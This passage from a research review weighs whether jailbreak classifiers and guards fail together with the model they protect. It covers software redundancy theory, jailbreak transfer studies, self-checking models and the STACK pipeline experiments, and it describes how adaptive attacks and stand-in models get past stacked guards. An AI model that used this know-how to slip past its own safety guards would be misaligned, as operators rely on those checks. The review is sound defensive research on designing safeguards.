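Suppose that method A fails with probability 0.2 on the first half of the inputs and never on the second, while method B does the reverse. Each fails on 10% of inputs overall, but they never fail together. In a less extreme case, A fails with probability 0.15 on the first half and 0.05 on the second, and B again does the reverse. They then fail together on 0.75% of inputs, less than the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

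Littlewood derives a similar result for redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. But better-than-independent failure is hard to achieve in practice, or at least hard to demonstrate. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment in which researchers planted errors. They say nobody could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system.

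Using different methods can still help when the correlation is positive. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, θ_A·θ_B is never greater than the average of θ_A² and θ_B², so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. It can still do worse than the better of those two pairs, which matters when one method is much less reliable than the other.

Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide components between methods when one working component is enough to keep the system safe. This applies to guards if any one of them can block a message. With five components and three equally good methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. They found no such simple rule for majority votes among three components.

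Two recent studies of computer programs give some idea of how much using different language models leads programs to fail on different inputs. One of them, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with 23 language models in place of the students. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

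Changing the programming language seems to have done little to prevent joint failures. Shape of Code reports between 424 and 426 joint failures among the programs in each language, so nearly all of the 429 inputs made at least two programs fail in every language. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, an ambiguous content policy could lead two guards to make the same mistakes even if they came from different developers.

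Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also support changing the model. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and measured how much majority voting helped. Voting among groups of five programs achieved 44% of the benefit it would have had if the programs had failed independently, but less than 30% when one model wrote the whole group. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style. However, the failures were ordinary programming mistakes, and nobody was searching for inputs that would defeat every program in a group.

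### What an operator can vary

A generator and its safeguards may share more than a base model. The table lists the main choices, the cause of joint failure that each is meant to remove, and what could still make the components fail together.

| What varies | Cause of joint failure it should remove | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Weaknesses learned in pre-training | Similar web text, or a common teacher model |
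| Training data | Missing examples and repeated labelling mistakes | An ambiguous policy behind both sets of labels |
| Text the component sees | Exposure to the same manipulative wording | Harm that neither component can recognise from its part of the exchange |
| Type of mechanism | Reliance on a language model's reading of the text | Dependence on the generator's network |
| Public or private weights | An attacker's ability to practise on the guard itself | Attacks that transfer from a related public model |

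Engineers have long given components different inputs. An aircraft may estimate its speed with several instruments that work on different physical principles, so that one cause is less likely to disable them all. An output guard that reads only the reply is a similar precaution. However, Littlewood and colleagues caution that even when the sensors differ, the software that processes their readings may share the same faults.

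Alotaibi and Ahmed group safeguards by mechanism. Some use surface statistics of the text, some judge its meaning, and some read the generator's activations. Others act on the first words of the generator's reply, or run several slightly altered copies of the prompt and take a vote. The last method should work if changing a few characters breaks the manipulation.

An old software experiment described by Littlewood and colleagues suggests that small changes to a prompt may defeat some jailbreaks and have almost no effect on others. Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made the Knight–Leveson programs fail, changed them slightly, and ran the programs again. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

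Keeping a guard's weights private makes attacks on it harder to develop. An attacker can test inputs against a public guard on their own computer as often as they like, without anyone noticing. They can test a private guard only by sending messages to the operator, who can log the attempts and close the account. This protection is weaker if the private guard comes from a public base model, because the attacker can practise on the base or on other models made from it. Keeping the weights private also makes it harder for independent researchers to find and report faults.

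### When the best guard shares the generator's base

Someone who thinks training matters most can reasonably object that requiring a different base model may lead an operator to choose a worse guard. If the best available guard comes from the generator's model family, the operator loses some accuracy on every message by choosing one from another family.

Littlewood and colleagues describe the same problem for a manager choosing how to build two redundant programs. A second method may be very different from the best one but so unreliable that the mixed pair does worse than two programs built with the best method. It is also possible for two mediocre methods to be so different that a pair built with them does better than any pair built with the best methods. The manager can't tell which will happen just from how different the methods are.

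For a generator and its guard, the deciding number is the conditional miss rate, which is the share of the generator's failures that the guard also misses. Call it m. If the generator fails on a share p₁ of attacks, then

P(both fail) = p₁·m

The guard stops the remaining p₁(1 − m), which is how Alotaibi and Ahmed express the value of a second safeguard.

Suppose an operator tries 1,000 jailbreaks and the generator complies with 300. The operator then considers four guards. The numbers in this table are invented.

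| Guard | Missed out of all 1,000 | Missed out of the 300 | Conditional miss rate | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same base, strong | 50 | 45 | 15% | 4.5% |
| Different base, weaker, independent failures | 100 | 30 | 10% | 3.0% |
| Different base, much weaker, independent failures | 200 | 60 | 20% | 6.0% |
| Different base, weaker, finds the same attacks hard | 100 | 60 | 20% | 6.0% |

The first guard misses the fewest attacks overall, but 45 of its 50 misses are on attacks that also succeed against the generator. The second guard misses twice as many attacks but is still the better choice, because its misses are spread evenly and the generator refuses most of the attacks it misses. The third guard's misses are just as independent of the generator's failures, but there are too many of them. The fourth guard has an unrelated base model and the same overall miss rate as the second, but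 it tends to fail on the same attacks as the generator and performs worse than the guard that shares the generator's base model.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a similar argument about whole approaches to AI safety. It points out that stacking techniques adds no protection if their failures are perfectly correlated, and concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of the others to one that fails less. This preference does not always hold, since in the invented example it is right for the second guard but wrong for the third.

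An operator can estimate the conditional miss rate by collecting attacks that have succeeded against the generator and running each candidate guard on them, as Zhao and colleagues did with Llama Guard 3. A guard developer's published scores usually can't be used for this because they cover attacks in general, not specifically those that succeed against a particular generator.

The estimate also requires many tests if failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 random tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. The result holds only for attacks like those tested. An adaptive attacker may raise the miss rate much more for a public guard than for a private one.

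The operator could also run both the strong related guard and a weaker unrelated one. If either can block a message, adding the second guard can't increase the number of missed attacks, but it has other drawbacks.

### What variety costs

Two guards that run one after the other both add to the user's wait. If they run at the same time, the user waits only for the slower one, but the operator still pays for both. An operator who already runs the generator's weights may be able to reuse them for a prompted guard, while a guard with a different base needs additional memory.

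Upkeep may cost more than computing in the long run. Guards from different developers have different input formats, harm categories and release schedules. When the operator's policy changes, staff have to update and test every guard, and decide what to do when two of them disagree. Redundant software has the same problem. Littlewood and colleagues note that Airbus used separately developed programs in the A320's flight controls, but that Boeing decided against this for the 777. Keeping the programs separate would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements.

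The operator might also do more good by spending the time and money on improving one guard. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which a second program masked about 70% of the first one's failures. Even at roughly double the development cost, adding a second program might be less expensive than getting the same reduction by improving a single program, which becomes harder as its more obvious faults disappear.

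False refusals are a more direct cost, and variety tends to make them worse. If any guard can block a message, the total rate of false refusals is

f₁ + f₂ − f₁₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of harmless messages that each guard blocks, and f₁₂ is the share that both block. Suppose that each blocks 2%. If they block the same messages, the total stays at 2%, but if they never overlap, it rises to 4%. Guards that make different mistakes are useful against attacks, but for the same reason they may annoy more legitimate users. Adding up separate measurements can also be misleading, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found when their full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts instead of the predicted 60%.

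It isn't fair to compare a mixed pair of guards that blocks 4% of harmless messages with a single guard that blocks 2%, because a guard catches more attacks when it is allowed to block more harmless messages. If the single guard were also allowed to block 4%, it might do as well as the pair.

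## Does relatedness predict which jailbreaks transfer?

Building a guard on a different base model is worthwhile only if attacks transfer more readily between related models than between unrelated ones. Researchers have mostly tested this on pairs of generators, and their results seem to conflict. Some find a strong link between relatedness and transfer, while others find almost no transfer even between two sizes of the same model.

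### Similar models fall to similar jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) ran one of the broadest tests. They applied 33 ready-made jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. Twenty open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, answered every input ten times. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

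The researchers defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the mean of the ten scores, and its success as the highest of them. If six answers score 0, two score 0.5 and two score 1, the strength is 0.3 but the success is 1. The two can differ a lot because a model's answers to the same input vary. For nearly one input in five, the ten answers included both a 0 and a 1, so a researcher who collected only one answer could easily have missed the failure.

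The study measured how similar two models are by giving both the same harmless prompts and recording their activations at the last token, at the same relative depth in each network. It then compared the activations using nearest-neighbour overlap, a measure that Huh and colleagues had applied to vision and language models.

For example, the four nearest neighbours of a request for a bread recipe might be requests about cake, pizza, yeast and soup in one model, and about cake, pizza, yeast and gardening in the other. Three of the four neighbours match, so the overlap for this prompt is 0.75. The similarity score is the average overlap over all the prompts.

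In this sample, no highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Low similarity therefore did not rule out two models falling to the same jailbreaks. In a talk about the paper, Angell (2026) called the overall relationship a loose correlation that became tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. He said that pairs from the same family tended to be more similar, perhaps because they share training data or one was distilled from the other. He added that similarity might be a proxy for some other cause.

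The target model's fragility may explain some of the strong transfer between dissimilar models. If a model complies with most attempts, jailbreaks will seem to transfer to it from almost any other model. The inputs also came from a standard collection, so most of this transfer consists of two models failing on the same items from one list. Some items are harder for all models, just as some inputs are harder for all programs in Eckhardt and Lee's account of software redundancy. However, the researchers found that a jailbreak's strength on the first model helped to predict whether it would work on the second.

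Transfer also depended on the kind of jailbreak, with persona attacks transferring far more often than attacks that put the request in a cipher. Angell and colleagues think that natural-language attacks exploit the way many models represent text, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models. But Angell pointed out in the talk that a model may also fail to understand a heavily disguised request and give a useless answer. Some of the difference could therefore come from how well each model decodes the text.

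### Making two models more alike

The researchers then made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. In each of three pairs, they trained one model, the student, on the other model's answers to harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests, so that its safeguards would not weaken. The student was never trained on the other model's responses to harmful requests.

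In each pair, similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. It rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen 2.5 14B learned from a larger Gemma 2 model, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. These are large changes, since the researchers had rarely seen a similarity above 0.5 between any two models.

They measured transfer from the student to the teacher as

T = (1/|A|) Σ s(x), summed over every x in A

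where A is the set of jailbreaks with at least a certain strength on the student, and s(x) is the success of jailbreak x on the teacher. They tried strength thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Transfer increased in all three pairs at every threshold. It also increased for new attacks that the researchers optimised on the student.

This is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation across 20 models. The teacher stayed the same throughout, so its general fragility can't explain the rise. The student had also learned nothing from the teacher about which harmful requests to answer.

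But distillation changes more about a student than its similarity to the teacher, and it can change which jailbreaks belong in A. If training makes the student harder to break, the jailbreaks that remain strong on it may be ones that work on most models, and T would rise for that reason. The increases in transfer did not closely follow the increases in similarity, which the researchers attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. They used only one training set-up and three pairs. In the June 2025 version of the paper, they wrote that raising similarity "causally" increases transfer. In the published abstract, they wrote "systematically" instead, which seems fairer.

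Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on external classifiers, such as Anthropic's, because safeguards trained into a generator share its weaknesses. They leave open whether the classifier should have a different base model. Anthropic fine-tuned its prototype classifiers from the model they protected, so by this measure the classifiers and the model might have been very similar.

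A listener at Angell's talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, but would refuse harmful requests only afterwards. Angell replied that a correlation based on harmless prompts is more impressive because they are a weaker test of the relevant similarity. That reasonably defends the general result but doesn't address the listener's example. Guard training, like refusal training, might change a model's behaviour a great deal while leaving its similarity score high.

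### What fine-tuned versions inherit

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) studied a closer relationship, between a released model and fine-tuned versions of it. The paper's text mentions seven released models, though its appendix lists six. The researchers fine-tuned each one separately on five datasets: two for general instructions, two for programming and one for mathematics. They then optimised jailbreaks on each released model and tried them on all the fine-tuned versions.

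Jailbreaks transferred best from a model's own parent. The table shows the results of the standard optimisation method for four parents, with 250 harmful requests each. The last column gives the accuracy of probes that use the parent's last layer to predict whether a jailbreak will work on a fine-tuned version.

| Parent | Worked on the parent | Worked on its fine-tuned versions | Probe accuracy |
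|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88 | 68 to 78 | 84% to 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 | 38 to 77 | 68% to 72% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 107 | 83 to 114 | 76% to 82% |
| Gemma 7B | 100 | 39 to 79 | 72% to 82% |

For Llama 2, nearly as many jailbreaks worked on the fine-tuned versions as on the parent. Fewer carried over from Llama 3 and Gemma, and the number depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. More jailbreaks worked on two of DeepSeek's fine-tuned versions than on DeepSeek itself, so some that failed on the parent must have worked on a fine-tuned version.

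In the clearest result, jailbreaks transferred to fine-tuned models far more often from their parent than from a close relative. Tan and colleagues used a stronger attack of their own to optimise jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B, and reached success rates of 54% to 69% on its five fine-tuned versions. When they instead used Llama 2 13B, which comes from the same developer and release, the rates fell to between 1% and 4%. With source models from other families, the rates were 3% or less. Inherited weights seem to have mattered much more here than a shared developer or training recipe.

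The 54% to 69% figures overstate how often a single attempt would transfer, because the procedure also tested its candidates on the target. On a separate set of 100 requests per model, jailbreaks optimised on the parent with the standard method worked on both parent and descendant in 12% to 24% of cases, on average. When the researchers optimised directly on the descendant, the averages were 36% to 50%. An attacker with access to only the parent was therefore a third to a half as successful as one with full access to the target.

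The probes' accuracy, over 80% on Llama 2, doesn't fully support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the parent's representations already determine which jailbreaks will transfer. The probes had to separate jailbreaks that worked on a fine-tuned version from all the rest, including those that had never worked on the parent. For Llama 2, 162 of the 250 jailbreaks had failed on the parent, and the "untransferable" class had between 172 and 182 members. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising jailbreaks that fail on the parent, which the researchers found the parent's activations also predict.

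Two features of the study's design limit what we can infer about guards. The "pretrained" parents were chat models that already had safety training, so the fine-tuned versions inherited their refusals. Some developers start their guards from similar models, as Qwen did with Qwen3Guard, but Meta started Llama Guard 4 from a model without safety training. More importantly, the fine-tuned versions all wrote answers or code rather than safety verdicts.

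The fine-tuning was also light, with one pass through the data that took about 45 minutes per model. When the researchers added up to 2,000 examples of safe behaviour to one of the datasets, transfer from Llama 2 fell from nearly 60% but stayed above 42%. Guard training is usually much heavier, so it might remove more of the inherited weakness.

### Optimised text that fails to transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that strings optimised on open models, known as triggers, could also jailbreak commercial ones, and many people came to see them as highly transferable. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this claim on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They used 25 harmful requests to optimise three triggers on each of the groups of models that had worked best in the earlier study. They then measured how much each trigger raised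 the share of requests a model answered harmfully.

Triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently between models. Transfer was worst for the six Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, where the average increase was close to zero. Developers had trained these six on preferences, meaning comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven had learned to refuse only by imitating examples. They were easier to attack directly, and triggers from other models also worked on several of them.

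Even between the two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, triggers did not transfer reliably. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B was almost useless as a source of attacks on versions of the 7B model. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that models from one family share their jailbreaks.

The target's safety training predicted transfer better than its model family did. Triggers from Vicuna worked to some extent on Guanaco 7B and Koala 7B, and all three models are based on Meta's Llama models. But the triggers also worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat, which has a different base, and failed on Llama 2 Chat. This supports the view that training matters more than the base model, although the evidence comes from generators trained to refuse, not guards trained to classify.

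Meade and colleagues also tried two other automated attacks, one of which produces fluent text instead of apparent nonsense. Both transferred inconsistently and did especially badly against the preference-trained models.

### Why image jailbreaks did not transfer

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to build images that would jailbreak several vision-language models, which read images as well as text. An image that jailbroke one model seemed not to work on others. Rando and colleagues independently reported the same result that year. This was surprising because researchers had long known that the same altered image could fool several image classifiers.

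*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Language models all receive text in much the same form, but many vision-language models each use their own adapter to convert images into activations for the language model. An optimised image therefore works more like a direct change to one model's activations than like text that any model can process.

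They illustrate the idea with two networks that always give the same output but encode their inputs differently. Let φ(x) be the first network's activations on input x, and let w be the list of weights that turns activations into an output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give identical outputs for every input, so an attacker who changes x affects both in the same way. But adding δ to the activations shifts the first network's output by w · δ and has a different effect on the second, because its weights are different.

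For example, suppose the activations consist of two numbers and w is (1, 0). Adding δ = (1, 0) raises the output by 1. Suppose the second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, so its weights are (0, 1). Adding the same δ leaves its output unchanged, because its weight on the first number is 0.

With more numbers, an accidental match becomes unlikely. Gupta and colleagues show that if the second encoding is a random rotation of the first, the typical size of the effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first network, is about

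√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, as in Llama 3 8B, this is about 1.2%, and it is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks on the images transferred between these classifiers, but attacks on their activations mostly did not. Changes inserted directly into language models also failed on most other models with the same number of activations, but could transfer when the two models' representations lined up closely.

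They then attacked 16 vision-language models with text alone, optimising each jailbreak on two of the models and testing it on the other 14. A single attack could work on 0% of requests to one model and 100% of requests to another. Attacks seemed to transfer better to models with the same underlying language model, while sharing the vision component made little difference. Image attacks also transferred, but only between models whose representations were closely aligned after the adapter. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, which appears to be a later version of the same paper, calls geometric alignment "the deciding mechanism".

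The failed transfers of 2024 therefore don't establish that image attacks can't transfer. A guard fine-tuned from a vision-language generator starts with the generator's adapter and encoding, so it may be one of the few models that the same attack also works on. Neither of the image-jailbreak studies that Gupta and colleagues set out to explain examined a guard and generator related in this way.

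The mathematical argument is also weaker for text than it first seems, because it assumes that the two networks respond identically to every input, which no generator and guard do. When safety training has made two models respond differently to harmful requests, an attack that works on one may not work on the other, even though both read the same words.

### Can the conflicting results be reconciled?

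Much of the conflict between findings comes from the type of attack. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that optimised sequences transfer poorly because they overfit the parameters of the model they were optimised on. If so, they should work best on models that have kept most of those parameters. Tan and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since descendants were vulnerable and Llama 2's larger sibling was a poor source of attacks. A persona attack relies more on the meaning of the text, which many models represent in similar ways, so it can succeed on models that share no inherited weights.

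This explanation does not account for all the results. Fluent optimised text also failed against the preference-trained models, so readable wording is not enough to make an attack transfer. An attack optimised on one model may overfit to that model, whatever its style.

The strength of the attack explains part of the conflict. Triggers that Meade and colleagues optimised on Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. With so few successes on the source model, the study could hardly have found much transfer from it. But a strong attack can also fail to transfer. Tan and colleagues' method succeeded on 89% to 100% of requests against Llama 3, DeepSeek and Gemma, yet attacks developed on those models almost never worked on the fine-tuned versions of Llama 2.

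Scoring matters partly because the studies divide by different totals. Suppose an attack works on 40 of 100 requests on the first model, and 30 of those also work on the second. Tan and colleagues divide by all requests, so they would report 30%. A measure like Angell and colleagues', which starts from the attacks that worked on the first model, would give 75%. If only four requests worked on the first model and three of those also worked on the second, the two measures would give 3% and 75%. An operator choosing a guard needs something like the second measure, since it corresponds to the guard's conditional miss rate.

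Measured transfer also depends on how many answers a study scores per request. Meade and colleagues took one answer, with the model choosing its most likely next token each time, while Angell and colleagues took the highest score out of ten answers. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is about 65%. A weak effect can therefore look like frequent transfer when a study scores ten answers and very little transfer when it scores one.

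The choice of grader seems less important for the Llama 2 result. Meade and colleagues graded answers with the first Llama Guard, which Meta built from Llama 2. A trigger that manipulated the generator might also have misled this related grader and hidden some successes. But Meade and colleagues also repeated part of Zou and colleagues' 2023 study with its original scoring method, which looks for stock phrases of refusal. Their results were similar on the models that both studies had tested, and they still found no transfer to Llama 2 7B Chat. They conclude that the two studies differ mainly because theirs covered more models. The grader can matter a good deal in other cases. Angell and colleagues found that weaker graders often counted answers as harmful just because they were not refusals, which exaggerates transfer.

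Reusing old attacks can make any model look safer than it is. On the Alignment Forum, a reader of *jailbreak steering generalization* asked why optimised strings had worked only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B, when the original study had reported over 95%. The researchers replied that they had reused existing strings without optimising them for that model and those requests, and had relied too much on the claim that such strings transfer. An operator who tests a guard only with strings collected from unrelated models could make the same mistake, and would learn little about attacks optimised on the base model that the guard shares with its generator.

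## Does one input defeat both the generator and its guard?

To defeat both a generator and its guard, one input must cause a different failure in each. The generator must write harmful content, and the guard must call the request, the reply or both safe. A jailbreak that transfers between two generators only has to cause the same kind of failure in both. The two failures can be hard to cause together. Wording that hides the purpose of a request from the guard may also hide it from the generator, which then gives a vague answer. A reply detailed enough to be useful is also easier for an output guard to recognise as harmful.

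Whether one input defeats both models also depends on what the guard reads. A guard that reads only the reply sees the attacker's words only if the generator repeats them, as it did in Wang and colleagues' prompt-injection test. A guard that reads both the prompt and the reply has more context, but the attacker can address it directly.

A guard that reads only the prompt may not have enough information to recognize an attack. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam et al., 2026) reports that Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of one type of jailbreak aimed at Llama 3 70B when it saw only the prompt. If the guard waits for the reply, the operator spends compute on a full answer even when the guard blocks it.

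One defense uses the transfer of jailbreaks between models as a warning. A tiny model, with about 130 million parameters, writes 20 draft replies to each prompt, and Llama Guard 2 classifies the drafts as safe or unsafe. If more than 15% are unsafe, the system blocks the prompt before it reaches the large generator. The threshold can be this low because ordinary prompts almost never produced unsafe drafts, so the system can catch a jailbreak that works on the tiny model only some of the time.

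With the better of two draft models, this reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with judging the prompt alone. The reduction was 57% for one of the two types of attack tested and 7.7% for the other. Using drafts also seemed to work better than judging the real reply, but that result is doubtful. The formula for missed attacks counts every attack prompt that a guard lets through, apparently including those that the generator refused, even though a guard judging the real reply is right to classify a refusal as safe.

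### Asking the same model to check itself

The easiest guard to build is the generator itself with a different prompt. In *LLM Self Defense*, an early test of this idea, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They then asked each model whether its own replies and the other model's were harmful.

When the question came after the reply, each model caught 98% of its own harmful replies and 100% of the other's. That difference is a single reply out of 50, too small to suggest that models have a blind spot for their own mistakes. GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms, while Llama 2 flagged 9% of its own harmless replies and 38% of GPT-3.5's. The test was also easy, because nobody tried to manipulate the checker.

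*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) made the test harder by adding manipulative text to 100 harmful requests. The first attack used text optimised against the generator alone, which got the open chat model Vicuna 7B to answer 95% of the requests. Adding a checker cut the success rate to nearly zero, even when the checker was another copy of Vicuna. So text that stops a model from refusing does not necessarily change its answer when asked whether the request is harmful. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harm and refusal separately.

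The checkers may partly have been reacting to strange-looking text, though. Vicuna flagged 91% of harmless requests that had an unoptimised filler string attached, while Llama 3 and GPT-4 flagged none. But when harmless requests carried the manipulative text instead, Llama 3 flagged all of them and GPT-4 flagged 68%.

Brown and colleagues then optimised text against a Vicuna generator and a Vicuna checker together, and also tested the same text on other checkers. The table shows one version of this test, in which the checker read both the request and the reply. The last column gives the conditional miss rate.

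| Checker | Requests the generator answered, out of 100 | Of these, missed by the checker | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (same model) | 57 | 49 | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 57 | 1 | 2% |
| Perspective API | 57 | 47 | 82% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 57 | 57 | 100% |
| Azure moderation service | 57 | 57 | 100% |

Aiming the text at both components reduced the number of requests it worked on from 95 to 57. But nearly all the attacks that still got past the Vicuna generator also got past the Vicuna checker. When the generator and checker have the same weights, an attacker who adapts to the checker can make both fail together most of the time.

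The other rows show that using a different model as the guard is not enough by itself. The moderation services from OpenAI and Azure missed every harmful exchange, although neither is known to have any connection to Vicuna. GPT-4 missed almost none, but it was a much stronger model, and the researchers had not optimised the text against it. With another version of the text, GPT-4 missed 10 out of 43 and Vicuna missed 21. All these numbers depend on a crude test that counted any reply without stock refusal wording as harmful.

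### Six guards around one generator

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025; peer-reviewed version at the AAAI conference, 2026), a study by the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, compares related and unrelated guards more directly. It tested six guards, one at a time, with the same generator, Qwen3-14B. Each guard judged the user's request and then, separately, the reply. The researchers hid the request during the second check so that a manipulation that had worked on the input guard would not automatically reach the output guard.

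ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and Allen AI's WildGuard had specialised training as guards. The other two guards, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, were ordinary chat models given a prompt that explained the task and included two worked examples. The researchers scored each chat model's output by how much more likely it was to answer "yes" than "no". All six guards were smaller than the generator, as guards usually are in real products.

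To compare the guards fairly, McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of a set of harmless requests. They acknowledge that this is too strict for most real uses, so the results favour the defender.

The researchers ran three existing attacks on two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT has 313 requests, on topics from fraud to violence, and some could have an innocent purpose. ClearHarm has only weapons requests that would be dangerous to answer whatever the user's reason. One attack used persuasion, one rewrote requests, and one made random variations. None was adapted to the guards. Each attack had between 40 and 1,000 attempts at a request and succeeded if any of them worked. GPT-4o graded the replies, and only those with the highest possible scores for harm counted.

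The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Guard | StrongREJECT: persuasion | StrongREJECT: rewriting | StrongREJECT: variation | ClearHarm: persuasion | ClearHarm: rewriting | ClearHarm: variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 76 | 25 | 99 | 100 | 62 |
| Gemma 2, prompted | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3, prompted | 33 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
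| WildGuard | 41 | 4 | 0 | 64 | 100 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47 | 1 | 0 | 77 | 42 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 28 | 4 |

The Qwen3 guard comes from the same release as the generator but has its own, smaller set of weights. The best comparison is with the Gemma 2 guard, which is about the same size and had the same prompt. Gemma 2 did better in five of the six tests and equally well in the sixth. On StrongREJECT, the persuasion attack could still get 33% of requests past the Qwen3 guard, about half its success rate against the generator alone. It could get only 12% past the Gemma 2 guard, less than a fifth of its rate against the generator alone.

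This is what the shared-weakness view predicts, but Gemma 2 may simply be better at recognising harm. The Qwen3 guard's worst result relative to the others came on StrongREJECT's rewriting attack, where it let through 20% and every other guard let through 4% or less. But a Qwen model also did the rewriting, so the guard may have had trouble with text from its own family, whether or not it shared a weakness with the generator. The pattern doesn't hold on ClearHarm, where the same attack got past the Qwen3 guard on 9% of requests, Llama Guard 4 on 28% and WildGuard on all of them.

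The related guard also beat WildGuard and both Llama Guards on persuasion, by a wide margin on the more dangerous requests. An operator who chose Llama Guard 4 over the Qwen3 guard because of the latter's family would have gone from 1% to 84%. Any penalty for being related to the generator was small in this experiment compared with the other differences between guards.

Persuasion almost stopped working against the two prompted guards when the requests had no innocent reading. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that persuasion exploits requests with legitimate uses, because both the request and the reply can then look acceptable. Some of the joint failures on StrongREJECT may therefore be cases that would be hard for any guard to catch.

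These percentages can't be converted into conditional miss rates like those in Brown and colleagues' test, because the attacker had many attempts at each request and each attempt faced two checks. With many attempts, even a guard that rarely missed a single message could fail on many requests.

### A prompt beats a fine-tuned guard

Two guards in the table share a base model, Gemma 2 9B. Google fine-tuned it to make ShieldGemma, while McKenzie and colleagues only prompted it. Surprisingly, attacks succeeded less often against the prompted version in all six tests. For persuasion on StrongREJECT, the success rate was 12% against the prompted version and 24% against ShieldGemma. On ClearHarm, the rates were 0% and 13%.

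A shared base evidently doesn't determine how a guard performs. The result only partly supports those who think training matters more, because they would also expect specialised training to help, and here the guard without it did better. Brown and colleagues similarly found that Llama Guard 2, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 3, did much worse on manipulated exchanges than an ordinary Llama 3 with a prompt. They suggest that the fine-tuning made the guard more likely to misjudge unnatural-looking text.

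Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, trained on many disguised attacks, beat a larger prompted model, so prompting is not generally better. But a guard trained mostly on plain harmful requests may be accurate on those but easier to mislead with anything else.

The prompted Gemma 2 guard also had some advantages. Its prompt told it to disregard any purpose the user claimed, and one of the worked examples was a dangerous request in an academic disguise, which is close to what the persuasion attack produces. ShieldGemma used a policy that Google had written for general use. Prompt format can also matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested seven prompt templates on five guards and found that the accuracy of the smallest ShieldGemma ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point.

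### When the attacker adapts to the guard

None of the attacks in the table were designed with the guards in mind. Existing attacks had a 0% success rate against the strongest pipeline, which used Gemma 2 guards. McKenzie and colleagues designed an attack specifically for that pipeline, and it succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests. The success rate was 33% when they used only a stand-in to develop the part of the attack that defeats the guards.

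The stand-in's guards ran on Qwen3, so changing the guard's model family did not prevent transfer. We can't attribute the drop from 71% to 33% to that change, since the attacker also had much less information about the target and used far less computing time. The researchers also chose the most promising attacks by testing them on the target's components, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Attacking one component at a time also exposed weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of them after the researchers reported them.

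McKenzie and colleagues recommend making guards "meaningfully distinct" from any model an attacker could practise on. A developer might fine-tune the guard on private data or build it from a pre-trained model it has never released. The developer should also avoid publishing the guard or a close relative, or offering either as a separate moderation service. They also recommend making all refusals look alike, so that attackers can't tell which component stopped them.

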